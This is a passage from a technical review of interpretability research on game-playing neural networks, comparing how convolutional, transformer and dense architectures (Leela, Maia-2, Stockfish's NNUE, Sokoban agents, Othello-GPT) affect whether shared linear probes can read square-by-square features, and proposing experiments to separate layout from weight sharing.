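Maia-2 starts with the ordinary convolutional layout and then turns it on its side. Let *X* be the output of its convolutional layers, arranged as a table with one row per square and one column per channel. In a network with square tokens, each row is a token, and a layer that processes tokens separately computes

*XW*,

which mixes the channels using the same weights for every square. In Maia-2, each column is a token, so the corresponding step is

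*X*ᵀ*W*′,

which mixes the squares using the same weights for every channel. The network still shares weights, but over the wrong axis for a shared probe.

A channel token starts as a map of 64 values, one for each square. After the first step that mixes these values, any entry in the token's vector can combine values from all over the board, so the entries no longer need to correspond to squares. Researchers could still read the convolutional half of Maia-2 square by square. In the attention half, they could tell which channel a token came from, but they could no longer use its original map to locate information about h4.

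Monroe and colleagues object that Maia-2 departs from standard practice in vision and language, where transformers divide the input in space. Each half of Maia-2 uses weight sharing, so a lack of it does not explain why the activations lose their layout by position.

### Boards written out as text

A written description of a board can keep the layout if every square has a fixed place in the text. The 2024 chess transformer by Ruoss and colleagues uses Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN), which writes a position row by row as a string of characters and abbreviates runs of empty squares with a number. A character's index in the raw string therefore depends on the pieces before it. For example, a pawn on the d-file is the second character in "3p4", where it is the only piece in its row, but the fourth in "pppppppp", a full row of pawns.

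Ruoss and colleagues avoid this by expanding the numbers, a scheme that Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) explain and reuse in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*. Every board position then has 77 tokens. Of these, 64 always stand for the same squares, and the other 13 hold facts such as whose turn it is and which castling moves remain. One can therefore apply a shared probe to the 64 square tokens and ignore the rest. The row-by-row numbering is a poor position encoding for chess, but it still identifies each square.

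Which tokens the output is computed from could matter more. Hamara and colleagues add one more token, CLS, to summarise the position, and their network computes its output from only that token's final vector. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the network for keeping information about each square in that square's token in the last layer. Leela's policy head, by contrast, scores moves from the square tokens. In the CLS design, a probe might find that local facts fade from the square tokens toward the output, even though these tokens still correspond to squares. The additional tokens could also serve as registers, which would reduce the need for the square tokens to store facts about the whole game.

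Probes do work on a model that takes a written board as input, but the evidence that the model uses the features they find is mixed. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* tests the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues for absolute pins, in which a piece cannot legally move because it shields its king from attack. A linear probe detected pins much better than several baselines did, and edits along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of the position. However, edits of the same strength along an almost perpendicular direction, the one for any alignment between a king and a long-range piece, had a larger effect. The network's recommended move also rarely changed.

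A maze can lose its layout when it is written as text. The convolutional maze solver receives a maze as a picture, but a maze can also be given as a list of connections between neighbouring cells. In a list, the token index gives a connection's place in the text, and a cell can appear in up to four connections that are far apart. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy et al., 2023) reported that a linear probe could reconstruct an entire maze from the vector of a single token. As in Othello-GPT, one vector encoded the whole environment, and the probe needed a separate readout for each part of it.

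### A board fed into a dense layer

The simplest way to remove the spatial layout is to pass the board through a fully connected layer, as Stockfish's evaluation network does. Stockfish is a chess engine that searches many possible continuations and uses this small network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Hamara and colleagues describe the network as an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE).

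Its input is tied to squares at least as tightly as Leela's. In the version that Stockfish adopted in 2020, each input stands for a combination of the player's king square, another piece and that piece's square, which gives 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs. An input is 1 if its combination is on the board and 0 otherwise. For a fixed king square, the first layer computes

*h* = *b* + Σ *w*(piece, square),

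where the sum runs over the other pieces on the board and each *w* is a learned vector of 256 numbers. If a knight moves from b1 to c3, the engine can subtract *w*(knight, b1) and add *w*(knight, c3) instead of computing the whole sum again. This is what makes the network efficiently updatable.

Each of the 256 numbers in *h* can depend on pieces anywhere on the board. Renumbering them in any order would not change the output if the next layer's weights were reordered to match. So a number's index in *h* doesn't correspond to a location on the board, although each input's index does. Location-indexed features therefore require both a board-shaped input and later layers that keep separate activations for each location.

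A toy version with three squares and one kind of piece shows what a probe can still do. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be 1 for an occupied square and 0 for an empty one, and let the first layer compute

*h*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₃, *h*₂ = *x*₁ + *x*₂, *h*₃ = *x*₂ + *x*₃.

None of these numbers belongs to a single square. Yet linear probes recover all three squares exactly:

*x*₁ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃) / 2

*x*₂ = (*h*₂ + *h*₃ − *h*₁) / 2

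*x*₃ = (*h*₁ + *h*₃ − *h*₂) / 2

When activations are not laid out by position, each square needs its own probe weights, and each probe has to read the entire layer. Training could produce a dense layer with one number per square, but nothing in the architecture favors this, and a researcher would still have to find out which number corresponded to which square.

Causal experiments are also harder when activations aren't laid out by position. Jenner and colleagues could overwrite each of Leela's 64 square vectors in turn and find that h4 mattered before they had any probe for what it contained. Overwriting the latest token's activations in Othello-GPT, or the whole of *h* in Stockfish's network, replaces information about the whole board at once. To test one square, a researcher first needs labelled boards and a probe that finds that square's direction, and then has to trust that the probe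 found the right one.

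## Which ingredient does the work

Most networks with location-indexed features have several properties that could explain those features. They keep a position axis, share weights across squares and process shifted boards in roughly the same way. Some also compute their output square by square. The table compares the main networks on these properties and shows whether researchers have read facts about individual squares with a shared probe.

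| Network | Position axis kept | Weights shared across squares | Translation equivariant | Output computed per square | Shared probe works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze solver | Yes, on a coarser grid | Yes | Partly, because of strides | No | Not tested, but single channels are maps |
| Sokoban DRC, 8-by-8 board | Yes | Mostly | Not strictly | No | Yes |
| Sokoban DRC, 10-by-10 board | Yes | Yes | Apart from edge effects | No | Yes |
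| Sokoban ResNets | Yes | Yes | Apart from edge effects | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | Apart from edge effects | Yes | Not tested with labels |
| Leela's transformer | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes, on pairs of squares |
| Maia-3 | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes | Not tested with labels |
| Othello-GPT | No | Only across moves | No | No | No |
| Maia-2's attention layers | No | Only across channels | No | No | Not tested |
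| Stockfish's network | No | No | No | No | Not tested |

"Mostly" means that one component has separate weights for each square, such as the pooling shortcut in the smaller DRC or smolgen in Leela.

Leela shows that location-indexed features do not require convolution. Its position code and smolgen let it treat every square differently, yet the shared bilinear probe still finds a future move's target square. Translation equivariance does not have to be built in either, although training may have produced some of it. For example, Leela's knight heads attend to similar displacements from many squares.

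Weight sharing alone is not enough for a shared probe to work. Othello-GPT applies the same weights to every token, but its tokens stand for moves, so it has no separate activations for each square that the probe could read. A shared probe can succeed on the Sokoban agents even though they have no per-square output.

Layout and weight sharing are harder to separate.

| | Weights shared across positions in the array | Separate weights for each position |
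|---|---|---|
| Position axis kept | Maze solver, Sokoban agents, AlphaZero, Leela, Maia-3 | Locally connected networks |
| Position axis lost | Othello-GPT, Maia-2's attention layers | Stockfish's first layer |

Every successful shared probe falls in the top-left cell. The critical case is therefore locally connected networks, which keep the board's layout but have separate weights at each location.

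### What each property should contribute

The three properties plausibly help in different ways: researchers can use the preserved position axis to find where a feature is represented, shared weights make it likely that one probe will work at every position, and equivariance lets the feature carry over to shifted or larger boards.

The claim about the axis fits Jenner and colleagues' patching experiments on Leela, which identified important squares without a probe. But the axis only gives the network a place to store the information. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, Bush and colleagues found that one-square probes read a box's push direction reliably only at layers 6 to 8, and the agent's approach direction only at layers 8 and 9. All nine layers have the same axis and the same kind of weight sharing, so neither property determines which layers contain these features.

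Equivariance helps explain why the larger DRC's convolutional body can run on bigger boards, although the routes it represents fade with distance. Leela cannot accept a bigger board without changes, because its position code and attention biases exist for exactly 64 squares. This limit applies however well a single probe works across those squares, so a shared probe does not guarantee transfer to new boards.

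The claim about shared weights follows from what a network could do without them. In a locally connected layer, the output at square *t* is

*z*(*t*) = Σⱼ *W*(*t*, *j*) *x*(*t* − *j*),

where *j* runs over the displacements in the window and every square has its own matrices *W*(*t*, *j*). Convolution is the special case in which the matrices do not depend on *t*.

Suppose the layer below changes its code separately at each square, so that it passes on *x*′(*t*) = *M*(*t*) *x*(*t*), with *M*(*t*) an invertible matrix. The next layer can compensate exactly by using

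*W*′(*t*, *j*) = *W*(*t*, *j*) *M*(*t* − *j*)⁻¹.

Its output stays the same. A locally connected layer can always make this change because its weights can vary from square to square. A convolutional layer generally cannot, unless *M* is the same for every square.

If a ReLU separates the two layers, *M*(*t*) can only reorder the channels and multiply them by positive factors. The "push right" feature could still occupy channel 5 on one square and channel 19 on the next. If each square used one of 32 channels at random, a probe that read a single channel would find the feature on about two of the 64 squares. Separate probes for each square could still read it on all of them.

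The same argument applies to transformers. Vision transformers also use the same weights for every patch, as Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues point out in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021). A transformer with separate weights for each square could also use different codes for different squares.

### Does training find a common code anyway?

A locally connected network can use a different code at each location, but training might still lead it to use the same code everywhere. If the same patterns occur at every location, the weights at each one are trained on similar examples.

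Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in the Machine*, tested this idea on image classification. They trained convolutional networks and locally connected versions on randomly shifted images. As the shifts grew, the locally connected kernels (the sets of weights at each place) became more alike, and nearby kernels were more alike than distant ones. With shifts of up to 10%, the locally connected network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.3% for the convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 72.4% and 74.9%.

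The kernel comparison is only indirect evidence for a common code. It uses the Euclidean distance between weights, which can shrink just because the weights get smaller. It can also miss shared features if they are in different channels at different places. Ott and colleagues measured classification and weights but did not test whether a probe fitted at one place works at another.

Pogodin and colleagues found that shifted images help but do not fully replace weight sharing. They compared two ways to keep the weights at different places from drifting apart during training: showing each image in several shifted copies, and periodically replacing the weights with their average. The table gives classification accuracy on three image sets.

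| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.3% | 59.2% | 38.6% |
| Locally connected, no remedy | 80.9% | 49.8% | 29.6% |
| Locally connected, 16 shifted copies | 85.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Locally connected, averaging after every batch | 87.4% | 58.7% | 41.6% |

With a 3-by-3 window, the averaging acts separately within nine groups of places, each made up of places three steps apart, so it does not make all places identical. On an 8-by-8 board, each group would contain four to nine squares. A network trained this way could use up to nine codes, so one could test whether nine probes succeed where a single probe fails.

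*Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (2020) also addresses the performance gap, noting that locally connected layers could in theory learn the convolutional solution but overfit in practice. The paper develops layers whose filters can vary across locations by a controlled amount, since the overfitting doesn't show that every location needs exactly the same filter. Researchers could use these layers to vary weight sharing gradually and see when a shared probe starts to fail.

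In the theoretical study *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) calculate exactly how much more training a network needs when it has to learn the symmetry from data. They train a convolutional network and a locally connected network to reproduce a convolutional "teacher" that applies one filter at *P* positions. If the inputs at different positions are uncorrelated, the locally connected network follows the same learning curve but needs *P* times as many steps, which would be 64 times as many for 64 squares. This is because each example trains the shared filter at all *P* positions but trains each separate filter only once.

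Board squares are correlated, however, so the factor of 64 can't be taken as a forecast for a real game. In the model, a shared filter makes related errors at correlated positions, and these errors add up. When Mori and Weber tuned the learning rate separately for each network, the locally connected network did better in short training runs and the convolutional network did better in long ones.

The model has only one hidden unit per position, so it cannot show whether training would store a feature in different channels at different places. It does allow units to process positions at different offsets from their own. Suppose six positions form a ring, each unit reads its own position and the next two, and the teacher's filter covers one position. Unit 0 can process position 2, unit 1 can process position 1, and every other unit can process the position after its own. The network then covers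 all six positions without error, even though its units use three different offsets.

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) also separates the effect of local windows from that of weight sharing. On a synthetic language with several levels of hidden structure, a locally connected network learned the first two stages about as fast as a convolutional one but needed more training for the later stages. The paper attributes this later advantage of the convolutional network mainly to weight sharing. However, transformers also share weights, and their later learning curve looked like that of the locally connected network, apart from a constant factor in training time. Sharing weights for each displacement, as convolution does, may therefore help in a way that sharing them across tokens does not.

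None of this work fitted a shared probe to a locally connected game-playing network, and no such experiment seems to exist. The experiment would be practical in Sokoban. A 3-by-3 convolutional layer with 32 input and 32 output channels has 9,216 shared weights. Giving each square of an 8-by-8 board its own weights would raise that to about 590,000, so 48 such layers would need only about 28 million.

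The experiment should compare one shared probe, 64 separate one-square probes and a whole-board probe on the same layer. If the separate probes worked but the shared one failed, the layout would explain where the feature is, and weight sharing would explain why it is encoded the same way at every square. If the shared probe also worked, the game and the training data would be enough to produce this common encoding. If only the whole-board probe worked, weight sharing would seem to matter even for keeping each square's information at that square.

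The result would be easier to interpret if the locally connected network started from different random weights at each place, because copying a convolutional layer's weights would give it the same code everywhere from the outset. It should also play about as well as the convolutional network, since a weak player may have no plan to find.

### Does the output have to be square by square?

Leela's output gives information about a move a clear reason to be on particular squares. Two small networks with a common first layer turn every token into a "source" vector and a "target" vector of 768 numbers each. The score for moving from square *a* to square *b* is then

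source(*a*) · target(*b*).

Because of this head design, Jenner and colleagues expected to find information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. Their patching experiment tested that expectation, since it covered all 64 squares and could have shown that other squares mattered more.

Maia-3 uses a similar product to score moves, with an extra term for pawn promotions. Its value head, which predicts the result of the game, first averages the vectors of all 64 squares. According to Monroe and colleagues, the head's later steps use only this average. Averaging favors encoding a feature the same way on every square, because opposite encodings on two squares could cancel out.

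The maze solver and the Sokoban agents have location-indexed features even though their dense output layers provide no such reason for them to form. These features can therefore form without a per-square output, at least when the earlier layers are convolutional.

The Sokoban ResNet studied by Bush and colleagues is cleaner evidence for this than their DRC. It has 24 residual blocks with 32 channels each, no memory between moves and no pooling, so it lacks the DRC's position-specific pooling shortcut. After the last block, it flattens the 2,048 activations and feeds them to a dense layer of 256 units. One-square probes could still decode both the push direction and the agent's approach direction.

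Probes for box pushes became more accurate until about layer 10, and probes for the agent's own path until about layer 16, after which both declined. The researchers suggest that the network first plans the boxes' routes and then works out its own movements. The decline would also make sense if the dense output needs only the next action, since the last layers would no longer have to represent the whole plan square by square.

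Adding probe vectors to the ResNet's activations redirected it, so the network uses these features. The edits were very successful at the first layer, although the probes were more accurate at later layers. In those later layers, the edits changed the agent's own path more reliably than a box's path.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained another Sokoban ResNet, with nine blocks and 4-by-4 windows. A shared probe that read 1,024 activations per square, from all the blocks, predicted box directions with an F1 score of 0.845. This is close to the 0.86 for their main DRC, which suggests that recurrence is not essential. But the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters, and they tested its probe on medium-difficulty levels and the DRC's on hard ones, so the scores are not a sound basis for ranking the architectures.

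One could isolate the effect of the output head by training the same convolutional body with different heads. A per-square head could score each action at every square with the same weights and average the scores, much like the small classifier that lets the DRC play on larger boards. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted that classifier to an already trained network, so it could not influence which features the network learned. If the plan stayed readable through to the last layer with a per-square head but not with a dense one, the head would explain the difference.

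### Convolutional and transformer networks in the same game

Monroe and colleagues compared two chess networks of nearly equal size: Leela-CNN, with 195 million parameters, and Leela-CF, which uses the Chessformer design and has 191 million. They put each into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. Leela-CF was stronger by 105 to 112 Elo, and the gap was larger without search.

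| Network, playing its highest-ranked move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Leela-CNN | 2096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |

Leela-CNN and Leela-CF differ in more than convolution. Leela-CNN has 40 layers and 512 channels, while Leela-CF has 15 layers, 1,024 numbers per square and Geometric Attention Bias. The researchers trained Leela-CF on a fixed collection of games that an earlier transformer had played against itself, whereas Leela-CNN was an existing tournament network. They report that playing strength barely depends on which kind of network generates the training games, so the source of the games probably explains little of the gap.

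They did not fit matching probes to the two networks. Leela-CF's greater strength is not evidence that its features are easier to read, and it would complicate a comparison because a stronger network may have more future moves to represent. A fairer test would use positions where both networks rank the same move and continuation highest, fit the same shared probe to both, and compare each result with that from an untrained copy of the network.

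Go would be an even better setting, because its rules are nearly the same everywhere on the board. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes vision transformers that receive the same inputs as the convolutional networks of KataGo, an open-source Go program. The inputs include 22 binary features for each point and 19 numbers for the whole game. Using identical inputs removes an important difference between the designs, but a probe would still need a baseline on those inputs, because they already indicate, for instance, whether a point may be part of a ladder, a long sequence of forced moves.

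*Vision Transformers for Computer Go* (2023) compares vision transformers with residual convolutional networks on measures such as prediction accuracy, win rate, memory and speed. These can help in choosing a Go network, but they do not show how either design stores information about a point. Fitting a probe at every point in both designs to predict whether a group of stones will survive could help show this, because each stone has a fixed location but its survival can depend on the rest of the board.

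### The same architecture with different training

A cleaner experiment on training comes from image recognition. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) kept a small transformer's architecture and optimizer fixed and changed how they prepared the training images and labels. The model divides each image into an 8-by-8 grid of patches. For each attention head, they calculated the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal.

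They tested three common techniques. AutoAugment applies automatically chosen changes to an image's colours and shape. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to their areas. Label smoothing makes the target labels less absolute. The table gives results on CIFAR-100, including the distance for the network's most local head.

| Added to basic training | Test accuracy | Distance for the most local head |
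|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |

On this grid, 0.316 is about 3.1 patches and 0.021 is about 0.2. CutMix and AutoAugment improved accuracy almost equally, but only CutMix produced strongly local attention. The researchers suggest that a model has to use local details when part of its input may come from another image. So two networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy can differ greatly in how they use spatial information.

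The full set of techniques had a much smaller effect on two other image sets, where the minimum distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 and from 0.301 to 0.244. Training on the second set used simple colour changes instead of AutoAugment. Each model had about 2.4 million parameters and was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

How far a token attends also doesn't determine what it stores. Leela's rook heads can carry information from the far side of the board and still store the result on the right square. In a vision model, a token that attends only to itself may already hold information about the whole image. The register experiments measured stored content directly, and their result also depended on model size and training length.

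Among game-playing networks, the closest comparison is between similar architectures trained on different games. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with three layers and three ticks on Mini PacMan, in which an agent collects food in a 13-by-13 maze while ghosts chase it. They found little evidence for the approach directions that had been easy to read in Sokoban. One-square probes could predict whether the agent would visit a square within the next 16 steps, and using a 3-by-3 patch instead helped very little. The larger patch helped a lot when the target also included the direction of movement.

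The agent may store the direction across several neighbouring positions, or it may store only the squares on its route, from which a larger probe can infer the direction. In either case, direction would be less strongly tied to location than in the Sokoban agent, even though both networks have the same kind of layout and weight sharing. Differences between the games could explain this. A Sokoban plan can run to the end of the level, whereas the Mini PacMan agent seems to plan toward nearby targets and often revises large parts of its route. The researchers call these results preliminary, and their Mini PacMan probes had only about 23,000 training positions, less than a quarter as many as the Sokoban probes.
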